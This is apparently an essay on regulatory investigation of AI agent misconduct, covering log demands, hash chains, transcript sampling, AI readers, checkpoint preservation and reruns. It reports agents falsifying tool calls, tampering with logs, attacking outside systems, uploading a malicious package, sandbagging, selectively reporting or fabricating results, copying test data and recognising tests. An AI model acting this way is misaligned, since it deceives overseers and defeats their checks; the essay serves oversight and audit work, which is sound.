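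A regulator also cannot easily obtain details that nobody recorded. The transcripts OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and the company said it could not feasibly reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for example by running a command that displays the date. When tested against known times, the estimates had a median error of about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. With an error that large, an investigator could not tell whether an agent saw a warning before or after it acted. Recording the times from the start would have taken very little effort, so AI rules should specify which records developers must make as well as how long to keep them.

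### What a demand must name

The regulator would do better to list the records it wants, because a request for "all records of the experiment" would start an argument about what counts as a record. The table shows such a list for the invented case, in which agents reported that a training change had stopped a model from deceiving its operators. They based this conclusion on 50 test scenarios in which the model gave no false account.

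| What the regulator demands | What it could reveal in the invented case |
|---|---|
| The instructions each agent received, and the tools it could use | Whether the researcher asked for an end to deception or only for a better score |
| The raw chain of thought | Whether an agent expected the change to work only on the 50 test scenarios |
| Tool calls and the outputs returned | Whether an agent opened the test scenarios before training the model |
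| The time of each action | Whether an agent edited the scoring program after seeing a bad result |
| Messages between agents | Whether one agent told the others about a shortcut |
| Abandoned and failed runs | How many changes the agents tried |
| The scoring program, what it received and each score it gave | Whether the perfect score was correct |
| Monitoring alerts, the monitor's settings and the staff response | Whether the developer had a warning and ignored it |
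| Human approvals, and what the person opened before approving | Whether the researcher looked at anything except the write-up |

The instructions given to an agent can be hard to assemble. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that they come from several places, including the task, the program that runs the agent and the company that provides the model. An investigator needs all of them to decide whether the agent cheated, because one task may forbid a shortcut that another allows.

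The wording of a prompt can also affect what agents do. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests agents on machine-learning tasks that contain optional, illegitimate shortcuts. GPT-5.4 took them in 62.2% of runs with the basic prompt, but in 37.8% when the prompt included a rule about validation. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell much less, from 78.9% to 73.3%. A log without the prompt would therefore leave out part of the explanation for an agent's conduct.

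Abandoned runs matter because AI research systems may report only their best results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that run experiments and write them up as papers. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the answers would not already be online. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, favouring high scores even when the training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes made up data or used only part of the data supplied, without disclosing this in the paper.

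Luo and colleagues then asked an AI model to detect faults like these. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and rose to 74% with the logs and code. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains that an AI reviewer that reads only the paper could not tell even if all the follow-up experiments in it were invented.

An AI agent's claims may not match its code and logs, even when a regulator can read both. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a research system for traceability and audited its claims on three topics. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of the claims still had an unresolved mismatch with their sources, code or experiments, and three other systems did worse.

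Finance offers a precedent for including monitoring alerts. Under Rule 17a-4, brokers must keep for 18 months the reports they generate to look for unusual activity in customer accounts, unless they can produce them promptly on request. If a software change makes it impossible to reproduce an old report, the broker must supply the settings that generated it. An AI regulator would need the settings too, because a lack of alerts means little if the developer had set the monitor to ignore the behaviour.

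### How long to keep logs, and at what cost

Storing text is cheap even at the scale of a large AI developer. If a developer's agents produced 100 million transcripts a week, as Anthropic's may, and these averaged 100,000 tokens, a week's transcripts would contain 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 40 terabytes of plain text. Three years' worth would fill about 6,200 terabytes and cost about $1.7 million a year to store at $23 per terabyte per month, a typical list price for cloud storage. The average length is only a guess, and large tool outputs could multiply the total, but even ten times that, $17 million a year, would be a small expense for a company of this size.

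Reading transcripts costs far more than storing them. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, having a model read that week of transcripts once would cost $10 million. Rules can therefore require extensive retention, but a regulator has to be selective about what it reads.

Keeping logs also creates risks, because logs may contain trade secrets, passwords, working methods of attack and private messages from staff. The risk of theft grows the longer a company keeps them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising transcripts and limiting access to independent evaluators. A regulator could reduce the risk further by reading most of the logs on the company's own systems and copying only what it needed as evidence.

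Three years would be a reasonable minimum for keeping the logs behind a safety claim, counted from when the developer stops using the model. Rule 17a-4 similarly requires brokers to keep compliance manuals until three years after they stop using them. Routine logs might need to be kept for only a year. But the developer would often decide which logs were routine, so even the shortest period must give a regulator time to learn that something has gone wrong. A 30-day minimum would have been too short at OpenAI, where agents had been using improvised message boards for about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

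### Using a hash chain to reveal changes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter produces a completely different one. With a well-designed function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the one before it:

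h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, record i is the i-th entry in the log, and h(i) is the fingerprint after that entry. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0).

Suppose the first three records in the invented case are "scoring starts", "4 false accounts in 50" and "agent abandons this change". The system combines h(0) with the first record to get h(1), h(1) with the second to get h(2), and h(2) with the third to get h(3). If someone later changes the second record to "0 false accounts in 50", h(2) changes, and so do h(3) and every later value, because each depends on the one before.

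The company could hide the edit by recalculating the whole chain, which would not take a computer long. To prevent this, it must regularly send the latest value to someone outside the company. A recalculated chain would then produce a value that did not match the one already sent. The value takes up only 32 bytes and can be made public, because it reveals nothing useful about the records. In 1995 a company called Surety began printing values of this kind in the *New York Times*, since nobody could alter every copy of the newspaper.

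The company can change records unnoticed only until it lodges the next value. If it lodges one every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour's records without being detected. The regulator must also recalculate the chain from the records it receives, because the company's assurance that the values match doesn't prove that they do.

To check one record in a simple chain, an investigator also needs every later record. A hash tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single value remains. About 30 fingerprints are enough to prove that a record belongs to a set of a billion, since 2^30 is just over a billion.

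### Why the regulator needs independent records

A hash chain reveals changes made to a record after it enters the log. It cannot reveal that a record was false when the system wrote it, as with the tool calls that OpenAI's agents falsified, or that a run was never logged. The regulator must therefore also demand records from the separate systems that agents use.

Compute records can confirm whether a scoring run took place. If a transcript describes 40 minutes of testing on eight chips and the system that assigns the chips has no record of that job, one of the two records is wrong. Network records can reveal a download or an outside message missing from the transcript, and storage records can identify the account that opened the test scenarios. The developer should keep each set of records under separate passwords, so that an agent that breaks into one system cannot alter all of them.

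This separation proved useful at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often edited the logs they could reach, but the edits did not affect the transcripts, which a different mechanism had recorded. Some agents understood this, including one that reasoned that it could delete the log it had access to, but that the scorer probably used another log it could not modify.

Independent records can also expose accidental gaps in logs. The investigators estimated that OpenAI's transcripts were missing 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they joined the message board, because the isolated environments the agents worked in sometimes reset. Two messages in the investigators' sample came from one of these gaps. The agent that wrote them later noticed messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

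### Choosing which transcripts to read

If a fraction p of transcripts contain misconduct, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts includes none of them is approximately:

(1 − p)^n

If 1% of transcripts contain misconduct, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An investigator who reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no misconduct can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, whether the developer has ten thousand transcripts or ten million.

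The formula holds only if the reader recognises every case of misconduct. If the reader recognises only a fraction r of cases, the chance of finding nothing becomes (1 − rp)^n. With r at 60%, that chance rises from 5% to about 16% for 300 transcripts, and the reader would need to read about 500 to bring it back to 5%.

Random samples often miss rare events. If one transcript in 10,000 contains misconduct, the investigator would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one example. In the invented case, a single agent altering the scoring program once would be enough to invalidate the safety finding, so the investigator should search all the records for edits to the program and use the random sample to look for problems nobody thought to search for.

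None of these calculations works if the developer chooses the sample. Three hundred clean transcripts selected by the company are compatible with any rate of misconduct in the rest. Selection can mislead even when nobody intends to hide anything. OpenAI assembled its first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages from the board and could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that its first set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

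A regulator should first ask for an index of every run and compare it with the compute records to see whether any runs are missing. After the company has filed a digital fingerprint of the index, the regulator can use random numbers to choose which runs to examine. If the company knew the numbers before then, it could leave awkward runs out of the index.

### AI agents as readers

Even a modest sample of logs may be too much for people to read. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. It explained each notable passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Including all their other analysis, they used about $300 worth of computing per transcript. For several of the behaviours, they did not have time to read much of the resulting analysis. A regulator that automates the first reading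 will still need enough people to deal with the results.

An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators found some during follow-up work, and many more only after searching specifically for tampering. When they instead asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong.

This difference supports Kirgis and colleagues' argument that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They are responding to the common objection that using AI to judge AI only moves the problem, since somebody then has to judge the judge. A model that makes a poor researcher might still read transcripts competently if the regulator asks it narrow questions.

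They also describe a case where careful log reading overturned a result even though no one had cheated. They studied 13 models on a test of airline customer service, using AI judges to look for badly designed tasks and then checking each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. On average, models succeeded in all five attempts on 40.0% of the remaining 25 tasks, compared with 20.8% of the full test. A regulator might similarly find that scores on a safety test were too low or too high.

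Published accuracy figures for AI readers vary widely with the material. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into the records of their own AI research system and asked an auditing agent to find them. The agent achieved an F1 score of 96.5%, a measure that combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. In a separate trial, people who could question the auditing agent found the planted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and the code. The auditing agents also found a real problem. The research system had gained access to test data while developing a model.

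Luo and colleagues' auditor, which was 74% accurate, had a harder task in some respects because it looked for faults of method such as selective reporting. Queen and colleagues designed their system to save every action in an organised form, and they knew which errors they had planted. A developer's everyday logs would probably be messier, and its agents might try to hide something. A regulator should therefore measure how well its reader works on the logs it is examining.

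The regulator could do this by writing 100 transcripts containing known misconduct, mixing them with real ones and counting how many the AI reader finds. If it finds 80, the estimate of r in the sampling formula is 0.8. The developer should not know which transcripts the regulator has planted. Invented misconduct may be easier to spot than real misconduct, which would make the estimate too high.

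False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains misconduct, and the reader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million transcripts, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct. A regulator therefore cannot treat a flag as a finding of misconduct and would need a second, more careful check before any person looked at the results.

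*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most practical guidance. Its contributors include staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR. It recommends checking a sample of the transcripts that an AI reader did not flag, since this is the only way to learn what the reader misses. AI readers sometimes report things that are not in the transcript, so they should have to cite the exact passage. People who check the results should ideally not know what the AI reader decided. If the investigators switch to another model, they should repeat all these tests.

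Investigators who examine only the transcripts of successful runs could miss some cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating by programming agents, found that some agents cheated and still failed the visible tests. A safety regulator would want to know about these failed attempts because they might succeed next time.

Dubois and colleagues warn that AI judges sometimes favour their own work or that of similar models. This is a good reason to use a reader from a different developer, or several readers, and to have people examine the transcripts where the readers disagree. *BAITBENCH* used one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A different developer's model would also be less likely to cooperate with the agents under investigation, though this is not certain because developers train their models in similar ways.

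The company under investigation would object to sending its secrets to a competitor. The regulator could avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on government computers. Such a model might be less capable than the best commercial ones, but the regulator could use planted cases to measure how much accuracy it was giving up.

### How much the chain of thought can prove

The chain of thought can provide direct evidence of intent. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because it would face a penalty for doing too well. Anyone who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that the model did not know enough physics. A regulator should demand the raw text, since a summary could easily omit such reasoning.

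An innocent-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and studied cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are old and current ones may differ, but the experiment showed that a model can leave a decisive influence out of its reasoning.

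Training can make clean reasoning even less reliable as evidence. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it. A regulator should therefore ask whether the developer's training rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought.

At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues searched for agents planning to manipulate their own chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. This is mildly reassuring, given how hard the same agents worked to falsify tool calls. But the search relied partly on what the agents wrote, so it might have missed an agent that concealed its plans. The investigators also could not understand some of the reasoning.

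The safest course is for investigators to treat the chain of thought as a source of leads and check them against what the agent did. If an agent writes that it will copy the test scenarios into the training data, investigators can look for the copy. If they don't find one, the agent may have dropped the idea. Asking the agent to explain the passage might help, but investigators would have to verify its answer too.

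### Appointing outside experts at the firm's expense

Few regulators could do all this with their own staff. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, UK financial regulators can obtain a report from an outside "skilled person", such as an accountant or a technology specialist. The regulator can appoint the expert itself or require the firm to hire one the regulator approves, and the firm pays in both cases. Anyone who provides services to the firm, or used to, must give the expert reasonable help.

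Section 166A lets the regulator have a skilled person collect or update information when a firm has failed to do so as the rules require. For an AI developer, that might mean building a missing index of runs or matching transcripts to compute records.

An expert appointed under a law like section 166, unlike Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI, would answer the regulator's questions and give it an unredacted report. The company could still argue about what the public should see.

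Independent experts would be hard to find because many of the people who can analyse millions of agent transcripts work for AI developers, have worked for them, or depend on them for access. An expert whom the company pays might also hope for more work from it. The regulator can reduce this problem by appointing the expert itself and barring them from taking other work from the company for a few years. It also needs some technical staff of its own who can tell a good report from a bad one.

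### The demand in the invented case

Suppose the regulator in the invented case has all these powers. It begins with a preservation order and a demand for an index of every run the agents started during their six days of work. It compares the index with the compute records, finds a few jobs missing from the index, and asks the company to explain them. They turn out to be scoring runs that crashed within seconds.

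According to the complete logs, the agents tried 60 changes and only one produced a perfect score. A useless change has a 1.55% chance of a perfect score on 50 scenarios, so luck alone would produce an average of 0.93 perfect scores in 60 tries, which is about what the agents got. If the other 59 changes did nothing, the model should have given about four false accounts per test on average. An average near four would therefore suggest that those changes were useless, while a much lower one would suggest that some of them helped.

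The regulator next looks for cheating. It has two models from different developers check every transcript for attempts to edit the scoring program or to train the new model on the test scenarios. It also plants some examples of cheating to test whether the models detect them. Its staff read a random sample of the transcripts that neither model flagged.

One reader flags an agent that copied a folder before training began. In its chain of thought, the agent described this as routine preparation, but the storage records show that the folder contained all 50 test scenarios. The approval records show that the researcher opened only the two-page summary before signing off. The safety report's claim now has no sound evidence to support it. The training change might still have worked, but the regulator would have to test the model on scenarios it had never seen to find out.

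## Securing checkpoints and running them again

To run that test, the regulator would need the model exactly as the agents left it. Developers save checkpoints during and after training. Months later, investigators can still give a checkpoint new tasks, or put it back into a recorded situation hundreds of times. A transcript records what an agent did once, so investigators need the checkpoint to find out how often it would do the same thing.

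### What reruns can reveal

Anthropic used reruns to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three of the incidents. Relying on the models' chains of thought, it said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. After rerunning the models from different points in the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that its claims about their beliefs had been too strong.

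In one incident, an unreleased research model attacked several outside systems, noticed the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original transcript would have given a reader false reassurance. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning the statement that the target was real.

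It is harder to say how long the attack would otherwise have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would probably have stopped within about 130 actions, since its chance of continuing past that point would be 0.945^13, or about 48%. But if a model that misses its first chance to stop tends to miss later ones too, the attack could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

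Reruns can also test an agent's stated reasons. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. In its chain of thought, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed the same tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic then restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and added clues that the internet was real. The model mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before. So its stated belief in a simulation does not explain its conduct very well.

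Investigators can also check a reported result by repeating the original measurement on a saved checkpoint. A result that repeats can still be wrong, because a badly designed experiment tends to give the same misleading answer twice. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors could barely distinguish sabotaged from honest safety research, even with a full record and the ability to run experiments.

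### Which checkpoints to keep

In the invented case, the research agents ran on one model and studied another. The regulator needs checkpoints of both, because rerunning the agents' model could show whether it tends to cheat on experiments, and testing the studied model could show whether the training change worked. The developer would probably keep the studied model, which it plans to release, but it might delete the agents' model after replacing it with a better one.

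Investigators may need to test an earlier version of a model instead of the final one. The fourth incident at Anthropic took place in January 2026 and involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not find the incident until August. If it had deleted the checkpoint before then, investigators would have had to test the released version, which might behave differently.

Intermediate checkpoints can also show when a behaviour appeared during training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases at one stage of training and 80% at a later one. A regulator could not measure such a change from the finished model alone.

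A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. To resume training, the developer also needs the training state, which typically includes a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages that guide its next update. At four bytes each, these three values add 12 terabytes. The table uses the same price as for the logs, $23 per terabyte per month.

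| What the developer keeps | Size | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, weights only | 2 TB | about $550 |
| One checkpoint with training state | 14 TB | about $3,900 |
| 100 checkpoints, weights only | 200 TB | about $55,000 |
| 100 checkpoints with training state | 1,400 TB | about $386,000 |

Even the largest of these sums is tiny compared with the cost of training such a model. But a large developer runs thousands of experiments, and requiring it to keep every checkpoint would be wasteful. A reasonable rule would require it to keep the checkpoints behind any safety claim, every model that ran as an agent inside the company, and a regular selection of checkpoints from each major training run.

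Some developers already keep some model checkpoints voluntarily. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise might not cover an early checkpoint like the one in the January incident.

### Seals and samples in nuclear inspections

A nuclear operator's books cannot prove that the plutonium is still there, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares them with the material. Its inspectors count the containers, choose some at random, weigh them, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory. They also seal containers between visits. One traditional seal is a metal capsule with unique markings inside. The agency photographs the markings before use and checks them again when inspectors bring the capsule back.

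The number of containers the inspectors check depends on how much missing material they want to be able to detect. An approximate formula is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers, d is the number a cheat would have to empty, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. If a store has 200 containers with 2 kilograms in each, a cheat would have to empty four. For a 95% chance of finding at least one empty container, β is 0.05 and the inspectors must check about 106.

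An AI inspector could do something similar with a series of checkpoints. The inspector would choose two consecutive checkpoints at random and have the developer repeat the training between them with the recorded data. If the result did not closely match the later checkpoint, the training records would be wrong or incomplete. But this could be expensive. By the same formula, if a developer had falsified four out of 100 stretches of training, it would have to repeat about 53 of the 100 to give the inspector a 95% chance of finding a falsified one. The method therefore suits a short training run, like the one in the invented case, better than the months of training behind a new model.

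Seals work less well for model weights than for plutonium, because a developer can copy a checkpoint without disturbing the original. A sealed copy preserves the evidence, but the developer can still use or change other copies.

### From the preservation order to the rerun

A preservation order for weights has to take effect quickly, before a routine clean-up deletes them. Under the US Stored Communications Act, officials can already require a communications provider to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a court order. An AI regulator would need a similar power for checkpoints, but with a longer time limit, since a serious investigation of a model could easily take more than six months.

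The order must cover more than the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that a model's behaviour may depend on its settings, the documents it can search, the state of its tools and the software that chooses which model answers a request. They recommend first collecting the evidence that disappears fastest. The contents of a chip's memory may vanish between requests, while weights are among the most durable evidence. A regulator that arrives during an incident should therefore have the company save the state of the running machines before copying any checkpoints.

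The company then calculates a digital fingerprint of each file and sends it to the regulator. This lets the regulator detect later changes but does not prove that the file contains the model that did the research, because the company could have handed over the wrong version by mistake. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model and configuration that produced it. A developer could create much of this link by recording the fingerprint of the weights each time it loads a model for an agent.

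If the developer has not identified the checkpoint that the agent ran on, investigators can use the transcripts to do so. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Investigators can feed a transcript into two checkpoints and compare the probabilities they assign to the tokens the agent wrote. If the second checkpoint's probabilities are typically 1% lower, the difference over 10,000 tokens compounds to a factor of 0.99^10,000, or roughly 1 in 10^44, which is overwhelming evidence for the first checkpoint over the second. However, if the company has not supplied the right checkpoint, the test will only pick the closer match.

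The investigators next rebuild the conditions of the original run, including the instructions, the tools, the files on the agent's virtual machine and the scoring program. They run the agent many times and count how often it repeats the behavior recorded in the logs. If it does not cheat in any of 300 reruns, they can be 95% confident that its rate of cheating in that situation is below about 1%. This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of reruns, so after 30 reruns without cheating, the rate could still be as high as about 10%.

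Investigators would learn little about other situations from 300 reruns of one moment in a transcript. Anthropic makes a related point about one of its tests, where more samples from the same moments would have added little precision because the samples were so similar. Investigators would learn more from ten reruns at each of 30 moments, although the 1% limit would then apply to the average across those moments.

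### What each level of access can establish

Researchers often describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they use these terms differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts the chain of thought as grey-box access and puts custom retraining in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) allows black-box access to include the chain of thought and treats retraining on custom data as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs and tool records but not the model's internals. A regulator that ordered "grey-box access" would risk a dispute over what that includes, so it should list each item it needs.

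The most basic level of access is permission to query the model and read its answers. This is enough to measure how often the model behaves in a particular way. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Queries alone are much less useful for finding causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial adviser's AI agent that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. A regulator who can only query the agent may be able to show that it does this systematically, but not whether the fault is in the model or in the documents it reads.

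Access to the raw chain of thought lets investigators look for the considerations behind an action. They can learn more if they can also edit the text and have the model continue from there. Anthropic needed this ability to test how its research model responded to the statement that its target was real. Outside evaluators do not always get even the raw text. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested four models for *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), it had the full reasoning of three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

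A further level of access gives investigators the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. Anthropic has a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. In 44 of 234 actions (19%) in which Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. This might mean the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's descriptions can include invented details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

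The deepest access lets investigators retrain the model, for example with part of the training data removed. Such ablation tests, which METR has asked for, are the most direct way to find out whether certain data caused a behaviour. They are also the most expensive, because removing data used at the start of training means repeating the whole training run. If investigators start from a late checkpoint, they need to repeat only the training that came after it, but they cannot test the effect of earlier data.

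Even a developer with all this access may not find the cause. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single explanation, but more training aimed at good behaviour reduced the problem in a separate test. A regulator might therefore be able to judge whether a remedy works before anyone understands what went wrong.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes outsiders' access to internals, source code and training data as "highly limited". The law already provides for some compulsory access, since the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code.

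### When the model recognises the test

A model might behave better than usual if it detects that investigators are testing it. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". They often measure it with a score called AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

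In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models, which scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. In 2026 Li and colleagues tested 12 models on newer transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, but Li and colleagues also ranked three companies' models by date, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Models released since then may do even better.

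These scores measure how well a model can tell, when asked, whether a transcript comes from a test. Models raise the possibility unprompted less often. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in a different test. The true rates could be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

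Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and a 2026 study of open-weight models that found at most small effects on their answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one evaluator declined to say whether a model was aligned because the model seemed to recognise the test.

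Investigators can make their tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues studied the requests sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and copied its tools and working patterns. When models were given ordinary programming tasks in this setting, their ability to tell the tests from real use was close to chance, and the best model was right 62% of the time. But the models could still recognise the scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotaging safety research as tests.

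An investigator who reruns a real incident has an advantage over Souly and colleagues, because the instructions and the first part of the transcript are genuine. If the model suspects a test while reading that material, it may well have suspected one during the original run too, in which case the comparison is still fair. Suspicion is a greater problem if it comes from something the investigator added, such as an unconvincing reply from a simulated tool.

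Investigators with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Tim Hua and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. However, they could check the result against the behaviour they had trained into the model, which an investigator could not do.

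None of these methods rules out a model that misbehaves only when it is very sure nobody will catch it. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but acknowledge that they might have missed a model of this kind.

### Conditions that investigators cannot recreate

Two runs of the same model usually differ, because the model chooses each token partly at random. Runs can still differ when this randomness is switched off. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with how many other requests the machine is handling. When the team kept the order the same, all 1,000 answers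 were identical.

A regulator rarely needs an exact repeat, because it wants to know how often the agent behaves in a certain way. Exact repeats would still help it check that a transcript is genuine. To make them possible, a developer could agree to use fixed-order software for its most important safety experiments, if the loss of speed was acceptable.

The agent's surroundings are harder to recover than the model. Websites change, companies fix the weaknesses an agent exploited, and nobody could lawfully repeat an attack on a real company without its permission. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were responding to messages from hundreds of others, so rerunning one agent alone would miss much of what influenced it. Investigators could replay the recorded messages, but the other agents would not react if the rerun took a different course.

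Where the original systems were missing, Anthropic had a Claude model write the replies they would have sent. Anthropic warns that these replies may be unrealistic and lead to unrepresentative behaviour, and that a model restarted midway through a transcript may misbehave partly because it is continuing earlier misconduct. In one test, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of reruns when the model had just read it, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Investigators should therefore restart the model from several points, including the beginning, before they attribute the misconduct to its general tendencies.

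### Keeping a dangerous model available

After an incident, a company has good reason to block access to the model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. But investigators then cannot run it, and a related model is a poor substitute. In Anthropic's simulated incident, the figure was 80% for Mythos 5 and about 30% for its successor, so testing only the newer model would have misled anyone investigating.

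Both aims can be met if the company keeps an encrypted copy that it cannot delete without the regulator's consent. The company and the regulator could each hold part of the key, so neither could open the copy alone. The copy could stay in the company's data centre, much as plutonium stays at the plant after IAEA inspectors seal it.

This would also spare the regulator from having to protect the weights from theft. An outside body with access to unreleased models is an obvious target. METR (2026) reports two incidents that it considered near misses: attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. A regulator holding complete weights would have far more to lose, because a thief could run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards.

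Investigators can do much of the testing without giving the model any tools. They can restart it at a chosen moment, read the next command it writes and stop before running it. Anthropic used single steps like this in some of its reruns. For longer tests, another program can simulate the tools' replies.

Some tests require working tools, for example to see whether an agent would find and exploit a real weakness in the scoring program. For these, the company's engineers could run the model under the regulator's supervision, on machines with no physical connection to any other network. Software restrictions alone would not be enough, since OpenAI's agents got around theirs and a configuration error connected Anthropic's models to the internet. The investigators should limit the length of each run, copy out only the records they need, and erase the machines afterwards.

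Supervised runs would be slower than ordinary research, and the company's engineers might influence the results. The regulator can limit their influence by choosing the tests itself, checking the fingerprint of the weights before each session, and having its own staff watch the runs. If a model seems too dangerous to run with tools even in isolation, the regulator can run only single steps and keep the checkpoint until safer methods exist.

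### The checkpoints in the invented case

The regulator in the invented case already knows that an agent copied all 50 test scenarios before training began. It orders the developer to preserve the model behind the research agents, the original version of the model being studied, and all 60 altered versions. If each of these 62 checkpoints has a trillion parameters, together they take up 124 terabytes and cost about $34,000 a year to store.

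The regulator's experts first repeat the original test. The winning version again gives no false account in the 50 scenarios, so the agents reported their result correctly. The experts then write 300 new scenarios, based closely on records of real use so that the model is less likely to recognise a test. The original model gives a false account in 24 of them, or 8%, and the winning version in 21, or 7%. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The developer's claim that the training change removed the deception is false.

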